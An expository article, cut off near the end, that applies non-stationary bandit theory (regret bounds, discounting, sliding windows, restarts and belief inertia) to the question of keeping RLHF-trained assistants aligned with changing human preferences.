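# What bandit theory on moving targets implies for aligning AI systems with changing human values

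## Bandits, regret and learning from human feedback

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among several options in which the learner sees feedback only on the option it picks. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and must keep deciding which one to play next. Mathematicians call the options arms and each choice a round. William R. Thompson studied a version of the problem in 1933 for drug testing, and Herbert Robbins gave it a general form in 1952. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) recounts this history and lists later applications to pricing, packet routing and online advertising.

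In the classical bandit problem, the payout rates never change. Researchers who study non-stationary bandits drop that restriction and ask how well a learner can do while the best arm keeps changing. An AI assistant that keeps learning from its users for years seems to be in a similar position, because what people want from it changes too. If the similarity is real, theorems about non-stationary bandits could help determine how quickly such a system should discard old feedback and how much error is unavoidable.

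### A choice between two answers

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two possible replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply opens with sympathy and then suggests one quick run-through. Suppose an assistant has only these two styles. In each round it answers one user in one style, and the user approves or disapproves. Users approve of the warm style 80% of the time and the blunt style 20% of the time, but the assistant doesn't know these rates at the start, and an answer in one style doesn't reveal how the user would have reacted to the other.

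The obvious strategy of trying each style once and then always using the one with the better average can leave the assistant stuck with the worse style. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the first warm answer gets disapproval and the first blunt one gets approval. The warm average is then zero and the blunt average can never fall back to zero, so the assistant stays blunt and loses about 600 expected approvals over 1,000 rounds. To guard against this, it has to explore, which means using some rounds to learn more about an arm that currently looks worse. In those rounds, it does not exploit what it already knows.

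Regret measures the price of this. With fixed mean rewards, it is the total that the best arm would have earned on average over T rounds, minus the total mean reward of the arms the learner chose. In the example each blunt answer adds 0.6. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a standard way of keeping regret low, the upper confidence bound rule. In each round the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

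average reward so far + √(2 log(T²/δ) / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried that arm and δ is a small number that controls the risk of error. A rarely tried arm has a large bonus, which draws the learner back to it; as trials accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the average decides. With K arms, the expected regret of this rule is at most 8√(KT log(T²/δ)). Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, four times as many rounds bring only twice the regret, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

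### Static and dynamic regret

When rewards can change, the arm that is best over the whole period may not be best in every round, so regret can be defined in two ways. Static regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the arm that was best over the whole period. Dynamic regret is the reward lost compared with choosing the best arm in each round. The two are equal if the rewards don't change.

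Suppose users approve of warm answers 80% of the time and blunt ones 20% of the time for 500 rounds, then tire of the sympathy, so that the rates are reversed for the next 500. An assistant that is always warm can expect 400 approvals in the first half and 100 in the second. One that is always blunt can also expect 500 in total, so the static regret of staying warm is zero. The dynamic benchmark, which switches from warm to blunt halfway through, can expect 800. Compared with that benchmark, the warm assistant loses 0.6 approvals per round in the second half, or 300 in total, and it would lose 600 if both halves were twice as long. Besbes and colleagues make the general point that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A learner that switched at exactly the right moment would have a dynamic regret of zero and a static regret of minus 300, which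 suggests that static regret is the wrong measure when preferences change.

More data on warm answers does not solve the problem. After 1,000 rounds of warm answers, the running average for warmth is still 0.5, well above the 0.2 or so that a few early trials gave for bluntness, so the averages alone give no reason to switch. The learner can detect the change only by exploring, and one that does very well when rewards are fixed explores very little. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any policy whose regret grows only logarithmically when rewards are fixed must have regret of order at least T/log T when rewards can change abruptly. Intuitively, such a policy tests an inferior arm only about log T times, so an improvement in that arm can go unnoticed until the next test.

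### How language models learn from comparisons

Developers usually fit a language model to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. They start with a model that can already follow instructions, then take three steps.

They first collect comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is usually easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score s. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model:

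P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))).

If the two answers have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either. If A leads by one point, the chance that the annotator prefers A is 73%, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. The fitted scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only differences between scores can be recovered from such data. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether both answers were good or both were bad.

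In the last step, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. They subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model, because the scores are imperfect and the model would exploit their errors without it. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose approach others followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last step, according to Lambert.

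Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, removes the separate reward model. At the optimum of the last step, the new model's probability of an answer equals the starting model's probability times exp(s/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score s gives β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the starting one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry score difference, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

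Neither method accounts for when a comparison was made, so one from January carries the same weight as one from December. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that both methods fix the signal when the data are collected, so the deployed model works from a "static snapshot of preferences". Suppose 80% of annotators prefer warmth in the first half of the year, 80% prefer bluntness in the second, and the developers pool the two halves. The fitted scores for warmth and bluntness would be equal, implying that annotators were indifferent, although most of them preferred one or the other throughout the year.

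*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the three steps of RLHF as a cycle that practitioners repeat, and Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training. New data will capture some of the change in people's values. But developers still have to decide how much weight to give old comparisons relative to new ones, and bandit theory offers definite guidance on that question.

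### Continual alignment

Continual alignment means updating a deployed model repeatedly so that it keeps matching what people want. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, treats it as a field of its own. According to the survey, it differs from other kinds of repeated training because the target itself drifts, since ideas of desirable behaviour change and are sometimes in dispute. The survey writes the training objective as a loss on current preferences plus a penalty for departing from earlier aligned versions of the model, with an optional term for memory of past preferences. Dynamic regret has no similar penalty and does not reward keeping an old commitment once another arm scores better, so on this point the bandit objective is narrower than the alignment objective.

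Feedback can change because facts, tastes or moral values have changed, and the right response depends on which of these changed. Liu and colleagues give a factual example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second answer. Before Zuma left office in February 2018, the annotator should have preferred the first. People wanted a true answer both before and after he left, but the true answer changed. A developer can check that change against a source without polling anyone.

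A taste for warm or blunt answers has no such outside check. The user is the authority on it, so there is little reason to keep serving an old preference. Moral values are harder, because a later moral view is not better merely for being later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that models that had learned individual participants' moral preferences became less accurate over time for some participants, but whether a model should follow such shifts is a separate question. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their simulation cannot distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that a strong tie to older preferences might sometimes protect people. An algorithm that sees only approvals and disapprovals cannot tell any of these cases apart.

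### The correspondence and its assumptions

Researchers already describe ordinary RLHF as a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees some information (here the prompt) before it chooses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses this setup, with prompts drawn independently and feedback given as comparisons. Extending the description to an assistant that learns over years gives the following correspondence.

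| Bandit theory | Deployed assistant |
|---|---|
| Arm | A possible answer to a prompt or, more coarsely, a style or version of the model |
| Round | One answer and one piece of feedback; for a model that developers update in batches, one cycle of collection and training |
| Reward | How well the answer serves what the person wants, seen only through approvals or comparisons |
| Drift | Change in how well each answer serves people, whether from new facts, tastes or moral values |
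| Benchmark | The answer that people would currently want, chosen afresh in every round |

The first row is looser than it looks. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), which treats every possible response as an arm in tasks with checkable answers, notes that these arms are extremely numerous and correlated with each other. Once the number of arms K exceeds the number of rounds T, the regret bound of 8√(KT log(T²/δ)) is uninformative, because it is larger than T and regret can't exceed one unit of reward per round. A language model can learn in this setting only because feedback on one answer carries over to similar ones. The basic theorems fit a choice between a few styles or model versions much better.

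The second row covers two kinds of RLHF that differ in timing. Chen, Chi and colleagues distinguish offline RLHF, which uses a dataset collected beforehand, from online RLHF, in which the developers gather new comparisons as the model improves. An offline learner cannot explore because it doesn't choose what data to collect next. The theory of tracking a moving target applies only when feedback keeps arriving.

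Even for an online learner, the theorems carry over only under five assumptions:

- drift is limited;
- drift does not depend on what the learner does;
- the feedback measures the target;
- exploration is cheap;
- there is an agreed benchmark.

Besbes and colleagues limit drift with a variation budget, a cap on the total change in mean rewards. Some limit is necessary because if the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the regret of every method. They also assume that drift is exogenous, meaning that the learner's choices do not affect the path of mean rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that interacting with an AI system may itself change people's preferences, which would make part of the drift endogenous. Regret compares the learner's choices with better choices along the same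 path, and if different choices would have produced different preferences, there is no common path to compare them on.

A bandit learner observes the reward itself, with random noise that averages out. Approval is a less direct measurement. A user may approve of flattery, and an annotator may be judging whether an answer meets a written standard, which may differ from what the eventual user wants. Averaging over more feedback of this kind gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Exploration can also do more harm than the theorems allow for, since they assume that a bad choice loses at most one unit of reward and has no lasting effect. An assistant that explores gives a real person an answer it rates as inferior. This hardly matters for tone, but on a medical question the harm may far exceed one lost approval.

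The benchmark is the assumption that is hardest to correct with more data. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Dynamic regret counts a refusal as a loss if the reward is her current request, but refusing is the best available choice if the reward is her original instruction. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by the standards of every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Someone must decide which of Alice's preferences supplies the reward before anyone can prove a regret bound for her.

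## How much change a learner can keep up with

Besbes and colleagues record the largest change in any arm's mean reward from each round to the next. The sum of these changes over all T rounds must not exceed their variation budget, V. In the example of warm and blunt answers, both approval rates move by 0.6 halfway through and otherwise stay the same, so a budget of 0.6 is enough. Because the budget limits the total change but not its timing, 0.6 would also be enough if users tired of the sympathy gradually, over several hundred rounds.

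Besbes and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a dynamic regret below the order of

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

for any V between 1/K and T/K. "Order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. For every method there is some sequence of rewards within the budget that makes it lose at least this much. They also give a method whose worst-case regret exceeds the bound by only a small factor that depends on the number of arms, so the bound is close to the best possible.

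The corresponding worst-case rate for fixed rewards is √T. Over a million rounds with V = 1, ignoring constants and the number of arms, regret is 1,000 for fixed rewards and 10,000 for changing ones. The average loss per round still tends to zero when rewards change, but halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for fixed rewards.

### A good arm that keeps moving

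The proof uses a simple case that is hard for the learner, which Besbes and colleagues illustrate with 64 rounds in four batches of 16. In each batch, one arm has a mean reward of 3/4 and all the others have 1/2. The good arm is picked independently at random at the start of each batch, so what the learner finds out in one batch doesn't help in the next. The good arm can change at most three times, and each change adds 1/4 to the variation, so the total is at most 3/4, within the budget of 1.

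Suppose there are two arms. Guessing at random earns an expected reward of 40 over the 64 rounds, while the dynamic benchmark earns an expected 48. To do better than guessing, the learner has to identify the good arm within a batch. Trying each arm eight times uses up the whole batch, and the expected difference between the two averages is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.23. The worse arm can easily end up with the higher average.

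The general argument uses the batch length that hurts the learner most. In a batch of Δ rounds, the learner can try each of K arms about Δ/K times, so it cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than about √(K/Δ). With a gap of that size, the learner loses about Δ × √(K/Δ) = √(KΔ) per batch, or T√(K/Δ) over all T/Δ batches. Shorter batches therefore raise the total loss, but they also use up more of the variation budget V, because the changes are larger and more frequent. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives Δ = K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3) as the length that uses up the budget. Substituting this into T√(K/Δ) gives the lower bound.

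Many small changes are the hard case. If the number of changes stays fixed as T grows, a learner can keep its regret to about √T, up to logarithmic factors, because it has time to notice each change and recover. This suggests that an assistant may find a gradual decline in approval harder to handle than an occasional abrupt change in taste.

*Hedging the Drift* (2019) replaces separate arms with options described by d features, which suits a language model because it can give very many different answers. The lower bound on regret becomes d^(2/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V now measures change in the weights on the features. A model that generalises well can thus avoid regret that grows with the number of possible answers, but the dependence on T remains the same.

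In a companion paper, *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) call the extra regret the "price of non-stationarity". They calculate it for a learner that adjusts a continuous setting, such as a price, and incurs a cost that depends on that setting. The cost curve is convex, or bowl-shaped. If it is strongly convex, its curvature also never falls below a fixed positive level. The learner sees a noisy reading of either the cost or the slope of the curve. The table gives their results, with the bandit problem added in the last row.

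| Problem | Feedback | Regret if nothing changes | Regret with variation budget V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex cost | Noisy slope | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex cost | Noisy slope | log T | √(VT) |
| Strongly convex cost | Noisy cost | √T | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Bandit with K arms | Noisy reward of the chosen arm | √(KT) | (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

The problem in the second row is the easiest, because the learner can use the slope to decide which way to move. Even there, a budget of V = 1 raises the regret over a million rounds from about 14 to about 1,000, again ignoring constants.

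### Remembering and forgetting

A learner facing change has to decide how many of its past observations to use. Using more of them reduces errors from chance, but the older ones may describe preferences that people no longer have. A short calculation shows how to balance errors from chance against errors from outdated data.

Suppose that the learner uses only the last w rounds, and that each arm's mean reward moves by at most v per round. If it spreads those rounds evenly over K arms, it has w/K observations of each, so the chance error in each average is of order √(K/w). The oldest observation is about w rounds old, and the mean may have moved by wv since then. The loss per round is therefore roughly

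√(K/w) + wv.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest at w = (√K / 2v)^(2/3). With two arms and a drift of v = 0.0001, at which an approval rate could climb from 20% to 80% in 6,000 rounds, the best window is about 370 rounds. The loss is then about 0.11 per round, of which 0.07 comes from chance and 0.04 from outdated feedback. The loss would be 0.15 with a window of 100 rounds and 0.23 with 2,000.

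These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constants, but the way they scale is more reliable. At the best window, the loss is proportional to (Kv)^(1/3). If drift is eight times slower, the window should be four times longer, and the loss halves to about 0.055. According to *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024), Krishnamurthy and Gopalan proved in 2021 that v^(1/3) T is the lowest worst-case regret anyone can guarantee when drift per round is at most v.

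Developers will rarely know in advance how much people's values will drift. Besbes and colleagues calculated how a wrong guess affects the bound on regret for a method that restarts at regular intervals. The bound doubles if developers assume a variation budget eight times larger than the actual variation, and quadruples if they assume one eight times smaller. When in doubt, it seems safer to overestimate how fast people are changing and discard old data a little too quickly.

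The drift v is also a rate per round, whereas people change over days or years. Suppose, for illustration, that approval rates drift by 0.01 a day. An assistant that receives 100 judgements a day then has v = 0.0001, as above, and its best window covers a little under four days. With ten judgements a day, perhaps from one keen user, the loss rises to about 0.24 and the best window covers about eight days. With a million judgements a day, the loss falls to about 0.005 and the best window is only about four hours. But these last figures are realistic only if the people whose judgements the developers pool want the same things and change their minds together. A popular assistant could follow a change in general taste quickly and still be slow to detect a change in one user.

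### Drift that never stops

If drift continues at a constant rate v, the variation budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so V = vT. The lower bound is then of order (Kv)^(1/3) T, so regret also grows in proportion to T. In the example above, the learner loses about 0.11 per round, whether after a thousand rounds or a million. Its long experience doesn't help, because most of it is out of date, so steady drift can leave the learner permanently behind.

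In their optimisation problem, Besbes and colleagues show that the average loss can tend to zero whenever V grows more slowly than T. Even then, the loss may fall slowly. In the bandit problem, if V grows as √T, the best possible regret grows as T^(5/6), so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many rounds. The result is similar for abrupt changes. If breakpoints keep occurring at a steady rate, the regret bounds that Garivier and Moulines obtain for their methods are proportional to T.

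A deployment with no end date can satisfy a budget that grows more slowly than T only if the average drift per round approaches zero. With a budget of √T, average drift could be at most 0.01 per round over the first 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over the first million. If feedback arrives at a constant rate, people would have to become more and more settled in what they want. That seems unlikely while the world, the users and the uses of the assistant keep changing.

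Growth in feedback could partly solve this problem. If the amount of feedback doubled every year while preferences drifted by a fixed amount each year, V would grow only about as fast as log T. But no user base can double forever, and one person's feedback will hardly grow like this. For a long deployment, it makes more sense to ask how large the loss per round will be than whether it will vanish.

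*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) bounds the average regret per round using the entropy rate of the best arm, which measures how uncertain the best arm in the next round is to someone who knows the best arm in every earlier round. Suppose users want blunt answers on weekdays and warm ones at weekends. The total variation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the best arm is easy to predict, so the entropy rate is close to zero. Change that follows a known pattern therefore need not cause a permanent lag. But the learner can benefit only if it has a probabilistic model of how preferences change, and it is doubtful that anyone could supply a trustworthy one for human values.

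### Which changes count

The variation budget V counts every change in mean rewards, including changes that make no difference to what the learner should do. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, give the example of an arm that stays inferior while its reward changes. If users began rating all answers equally more generously or more strictly, V could become very large even though the best answer never changed.

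The number of breakpoints, L, is a simpler measure but has the same defect. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead use S, which counts only changes in which arm is best. This is better but still too strict, because the best arm may switch repeatedly between two that are almost equally good.

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only significant shifts. An arm has significant regret over the rounds from s₁ to s₂ if the gaps between its mean reward and the best arm's in each round add up to at least √(K(s₂ − s₁)), where K is the number of arms. Even with fixed mean rewards, a good learner may lose about this much in the worst case, so a smaller shortfall adds little to the loss. A significant shift occurs once every arm has had significant regret over some stretch of rounds since the previous significant shift.

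With two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.6, the loss from choosing the worse arm becomes clearly significant after about six rounds. With a gap of 0.1, this takes about 200 rounds, so if the lead reverses for only 100 rounds, the reversal does not count as a significant change.

Suppose the example of warm and blunt answers also has a third, neutral style, which 78% of users approve of throughout the 1,000 rounds. Halfway through, the best style changes from warm to blunt. This gives one breakpoint, one change of best arm and a variation of 0.6. But there is no significant shift, because the neutral style is never more than 0.02 behind the best one, and with three arms a gap of 0.02 would have to last about 7,500 rounds for the loss to become significant. An assistant that settled on the neutral style would lose only 20 expected approvals in total, without having to detect the change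 in tastes.

| Measure | What it counts | Achievable regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Variation V | Total size of all changes in mean rewards | √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| Breakpoints L | Every round in which some arm's rewards change | √(K(L + 1)T) |
| Best-arm changes S | Changes in which arm is best | √(K(S + 1)T) |
| Significant shifts | Changes that leave no arm safe to keep playing | √(K(shifts + 1)T) |

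Significant shifts never outnumber changes of best arm, so the last guarantee is at least as good as the two above it. Suk and Kpotufe's method achieves it without knowing the number of shifts in advance. It also achieves the rate in the first row, because each significant shift requires a certain amount of variation.

An assistant can avoid a permanent lag even when people's opinions of individual answers change constantly, as long as some answer remains nearly as good as the best one throughout and the assistant keeps using it. If significant shifts occur at a steady rate, however, regret is again proportional to T and the lag returns. To find out which case applies, a developer would need to know whether the good answers of a few years ago are still nearly as good as the best available now, rather than how much people's ratings have moved.

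*Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) extends the idea of significant shifts to a continuous range of options in which similar options have similar rewards. A setting for how warm an answer should be would fit this description. When there are infinitely many unrelated arms, a learner can try only a sample of them. According to *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025), a poor learner can then trigger a "significant shift" even though nothing has changed, because its sample never contained a good arm. Similarly, a developer who sees low approval for every candidate answer might mistake a weak set of candidates for a change in what people want.

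A learner could also aim for an arm that is good enough. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, count a loss only when the chosen arm's mean reward is below a fixed threshold, and assume that at least one arm is always above it. If rewards never change, the total loss can stay below a constant however long the learner continues. A single change at an unknown time makes the unavoidable worst-case loss grow with log T. With L stretches of fixed rewards, this loss is of order L log T, if L is at least two and small compared with T. That is far less than √T when changes are few. Even with changes, the total loss can stay below a constant if no arm that is good enough ever stops being so. An assistant that aims only for acceptable answers may therefore have a much easier task if what is acceptable rarely changes.

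### Less noise

People's judgements are noisy, and better feedback would reduce the noise. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, calculates how much this would help. Let Q be a limit on the total noise, found by taking the largest variance of any arm's reward in each round and adding these up. If the learner knows Q and V in advance, the best achievable worst-case regret is, up to one logarithmic factor, the smaller of T and

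K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) × min(V, √V).

The first term comes from trying each arm once, the second from estimating rewards that don't change, and the third from estimating noisy rewards while they drift. The last comes from monitoring, which means checking whether other arms have improved. It does not contain Q, so it remains even when there is no noise. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2017) had already combined variance and drift in one bound, but Zhang's result is sharper, especially for small amounts of drift.

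With two arms, V = 1 and a million rounds, the formula gives a loss of about 10,000 at the highest possible noise and about 1,400 with no noise. Approval from a varied group of users is probably near the noisy end. If 80% of users approve of an answer, a single user's verdict has a variance of 0.16, out of a maximum of 0.25. More careful or more consistent judges could reduce the loss considerably.

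Even exact measurements could not remove the lag under steady drift. Suppose one trial reveals an arm's exact mean reward, and the learner tries each of the K arms once every H rounds. These trials reduce reward by up to K/H per round, and between trials the learner's estimates may be off by up to about Hv, where v is the drift per round. For two arms and v = 0.0001, the best interval is about 140 rounds and the loss is about 0.03 per round. This is well below the loss of 0.11 in the noisy case, but it doesn't shrink with time either.

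### Retrying rejected answers

The regret incurred by monitoring inferior arms also explains why a policy with logarithmic regret in a fixed world does so badly once breakpoints occur, with regret of order at least T/log T. Garivier and Moulines' proof starts from a world in which rewards never change. If a policy tries some inferior arm N times in T rounds there, it tries that arm about once in a typical period of about T/N rounds. If the arm then becomes the best one during a single such period, the policy will probably not detect the change and will incur regret in nearly every round of the period.

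Regret in the fixed world is at least proportional to N, and regret in the changed world is proportional to T/N, so their product is at least of order T for any policy. A policy can keep both near √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 in each world. If the policy reduces regret in the fixed world to log T, or about 14, regret in the changed world rises to about 72,000.

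Zhang gives a version of this trade-off without noise. Suppose an assistant's usual answer always scores 0.5 points and an alternative scores 0.25, but the alternative may at some point improve to 0.75. Over a million rounds, an assistant that retries the alternative with probability 1/1,000 in each round makes about 1,000 trials and loses 250 points on them if nothing changes. If the alternative does improve, the assistant takes about 1,000 rounds to find out and loses roughly another 250 points. With a probability of 1/100,000, it loses only 2.5 points on trials, but the improvement could go unnoticed for 100,000 rounds, losing it 25,000 points.

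To keep up with people, an assistant must therefore continue to retry answers they once rejected. The methods of Suk and Kpotufe and of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues both schedule such trials for discarded arms. In the second method, trials meant to detect small improvements last longer and happen less often, because small differences take many observations to establish.

Retrying abandoned options matters most when feedback shows no sign of a change. Suppose that users once disliked clarifying questions, so the assistant stopped asking them. Years later users would welcome the questions, but they still approve of the direct answers as often as before. No amount of feedback on the direct answers would reveal the change. The problem is easier if a change affects all arms together, as when users suddenly come to dislike warm answers and like blunt ones, because feedback on the arm in use then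 reveals the change. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presents a method for this case, and Zhang notes that it keeps logarithmic regret when rewards are fixed.

Retrying answers is harder to justify when people rejected them as dangerous. Developers could instead show these answers to annotators from time to time, without changing the deployed assistant. This would avoid exposing users to the answers, but it would detect a change in users' views only if the annotators' views had changed in the same way.

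## Discounting, sliding windows, restarts and change detection

Algorithms for changing rewards differ mainly in how they forget old observations. A learner can gradually give them less weight, drop them at a fixed age, restart on a schedule, or restart when it detects a change. Forgetting also drives exploration, because once the learner has lost its data on an arm, that arm's value is uncertain again and the arm is worth retrying.

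### Discounted UCB

Garivier and Moulines analysed discounted UCB, a version of the upper confidence bound rule that Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed in 2006. An observation that is a rounds old gets the weight g^a, where the discount factor g is slightly below 1. For each arm, the learner adds up the weights of the rounds in which it chose that arm, which gives a discounted count N. It then multiplies each reward from the arm by its weight, adds up the results and divides by N to get a weighted mean. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it picks the arm with the highest value of

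weighted mean + 2√(ξ log n / N),

where n is the sum of all the arms' discounted counts and ξ is a constant of about 1/2.

The weights 1, g, g² and so on never add up to more than 1/(1 − g), however long the learner runs. With g = 0.99, the discounted counts of all arms total at most 100, so the learner has an effective memory of about 100 rounds. An observation's weight fades gradually, to half after 69 rounds and 37% after 100. Suppose an assistant has given 500 warm answers with 80% approval, and approval then drops to 20%. After another 100 warm answers, the ordinary average is still 70%, while the discounted average has fallen to about 42%.

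The discounted count of an unused arm also halves every 69 rounds, so its bonus keeps growing until the learner tries it again. These repeated trials reduce reward even if nothing changes. With approval rates fixed at 80% and 20%, g = 0.99 and ξ = 1/2, the two arms' values balance when the assistant gives blunt answers in about 11% of rounds. With a memory of 10,000 rounds, that share drops to less than 0.5%.

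A rough calculation shows how the best g depends on the number of changes, L. With a memory of m rounds, the learner has to re-examine each inferior arm about T/m times, and each change misleads it for about m rounds. The total cost is roughly T/m + Lm, which is smallest at m = √(T/L). Garivier and Moulines' more careful analysis gives

g = 1 − ¼√(L/T),

or a memory of 4√(T/L) rounds. Over a million rounds, that means 4,000 rounds for one change and 400 for a hundred. Regret is then of order √(LT) log T, provided that the gaps between arms don't shrink as T grows.

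A moderately wrong guess about L does little harm. A guess four times too high or too low makes the memory m wrong by a factor of two, which raises the loss T/m + Lm by only 25%. A guess wrong by a factor of 100 makes the loss about five times as large. For a deployment with no end date, Garivier and Moulines replace L/T with the rate r at which changes occur, which gives g = 1 − √r/4, so the developer doesn't need to know T.

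### Sliding-window UCB

Garivier and Moulines also introduced sliding-window UCB, which gives full weight to the last w rounds and none to anything older. The learner picks the arm with the highest value of

mean over the window + √(ξ log w / N),

where N is now the plain number of times it chose the arm within the window. (During the first w rounds, the number of rounds so far replaces w in the logarithm.) They recommend w = 2√(T log T / L), which over a million rounds is about 7,400 for one change and 740 for a hundred. Regret is then of order √(LT log T), better than the bound for discounting by a factor of √(log T).

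The window removes all feedback from before a change once w rounds have passed, whereas a discounted average always gives that feedback some weight. However, the learner has to store its last w choices and rewards to use a window, and discounting needs only two running totals per arm.

In one simulation, Garivier and Moulines used 10,000 rounds and three arms with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third arm rose to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 in round 5,000. Ordinary UCB found the improvement quickly, because it had rarely tried that arm and its estimate was still uncertain. It then took a very long time to return to the first arm. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, an arm needs another 8,000 averaging 0.4 before its overall mean falls to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained. The discounted and sliding-window versions recovered much faster and performed about equally well.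 They also kept up in a second simulation, in which one arm rose and fell smoothly. This suggests that choosing between discounting and a sliding window matters less than choosing a sensible length of memory.

### Scheduled restarts

A learner can also forget everything at once. Rexp3, an algorithm by Besbes and colleagues, divides the T rounds into batches and runs an older algorithm, Exp3, afresh in each. Its regret comes close to their lower bound for a given variation budget V.

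Exp3 starts with a weight of 1 for every arm. In each round it takes the following steps:

1. It gives each arm a probability of (1 − γ) × (the arm's share of the total weight) + γ/K, where γ is a small number that guarantees some exploration.
2. It draws an arm at random with these probabilities and observes the reward.
3. It divides the reward by the probability of the arm it drew. A success on an arm with a 10% chance counts ten times, which makes up for the rounds in which the learner tried something else.
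4. It multiplies that arm's weight by exp(γ × adjusted reward / K), so arms that do well become more likely.

At the end of the batch Rexp3 resets all the weights to 1. The recommended batch length is

(K log K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3),

rounded up. For two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, this gives 11,151 rounds, so the learner uses 90 batches, the last of them shorter. The matching γ is about 0.0085, and each arm therefore always keeps a probability of at least 0.4%.

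Besbes and colleagues bound the loss in two parts. Exp3 loses at most about 326 per batch compared with the single best arm for that batch, or about 29,600 over all the batches, allowing for rounding. The best single arm may also fall behind when rewards change during a batch, which adds at most 2 × 11,151 × V, or about 22,300. The total is at most about 51,900, or 5.2% of the maximum possible reward. The formula (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) without its constant gives only 12,600 for the same case, so omitted constants can matter a good deal in practice.

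In simulations with V = 3 and up to 40,000 rounds, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew as about T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When they let V grow as √T, regret grew as about T^0.92, against a prediction of T^0.83. Over horizons of this length, the average loss seems to shrink more slowly than the asymptotic rate implies.

### Belief inertia

In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) study how badly a single change can mislead standard algorithms. They use "belief inertia" to mean that evidence from before a change makes a learner slow to revise its ranking of the arms.

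Their simplest example of a learner that keeps exploring is ε-greedy, which chooses a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the best average. Suppose one arm always pays 1/2, and a second pays 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The second arm's average can't exceed 1/2 until the learner has tried it more often after the change than before. Exploring more means trying the arm more often after the change, but also before it. Because the two halves are equally long, there is at least a 50% chance that the second arm's average never exceeds 1/2. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, for any ε, there is a case with at most one change in which ε-greedy's regret is at least T/8.

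Ordinary UCB can do worse. In one construction, all arms give zero reward for a while and the learner tries them equally often. Then one arm starts to give a reward of 1 and the others a very small reward. If UCB tries one of the others next, the small reward raises that arm's average by more than the extra trial reduces its bonus. That arm then ranks first, and UCB chooses it for all the remaining rounds. With two arms and a million rounds, the change can come after about 38,000 rounds, and the poor arm's reward can be about 0.04. The expected loss is then more than 450,000. Real feedback is noisy and is unlikely to fit this pattern exactly, but in the worst case UCB's bonus doesn't protect against even one change.

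A sliding window limits this inertia because the old observations eventually drop out. But Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every window length there is a case with at most one change in which sliding-window UCB loses at least

(1/20) × min{T, (K log T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)}.
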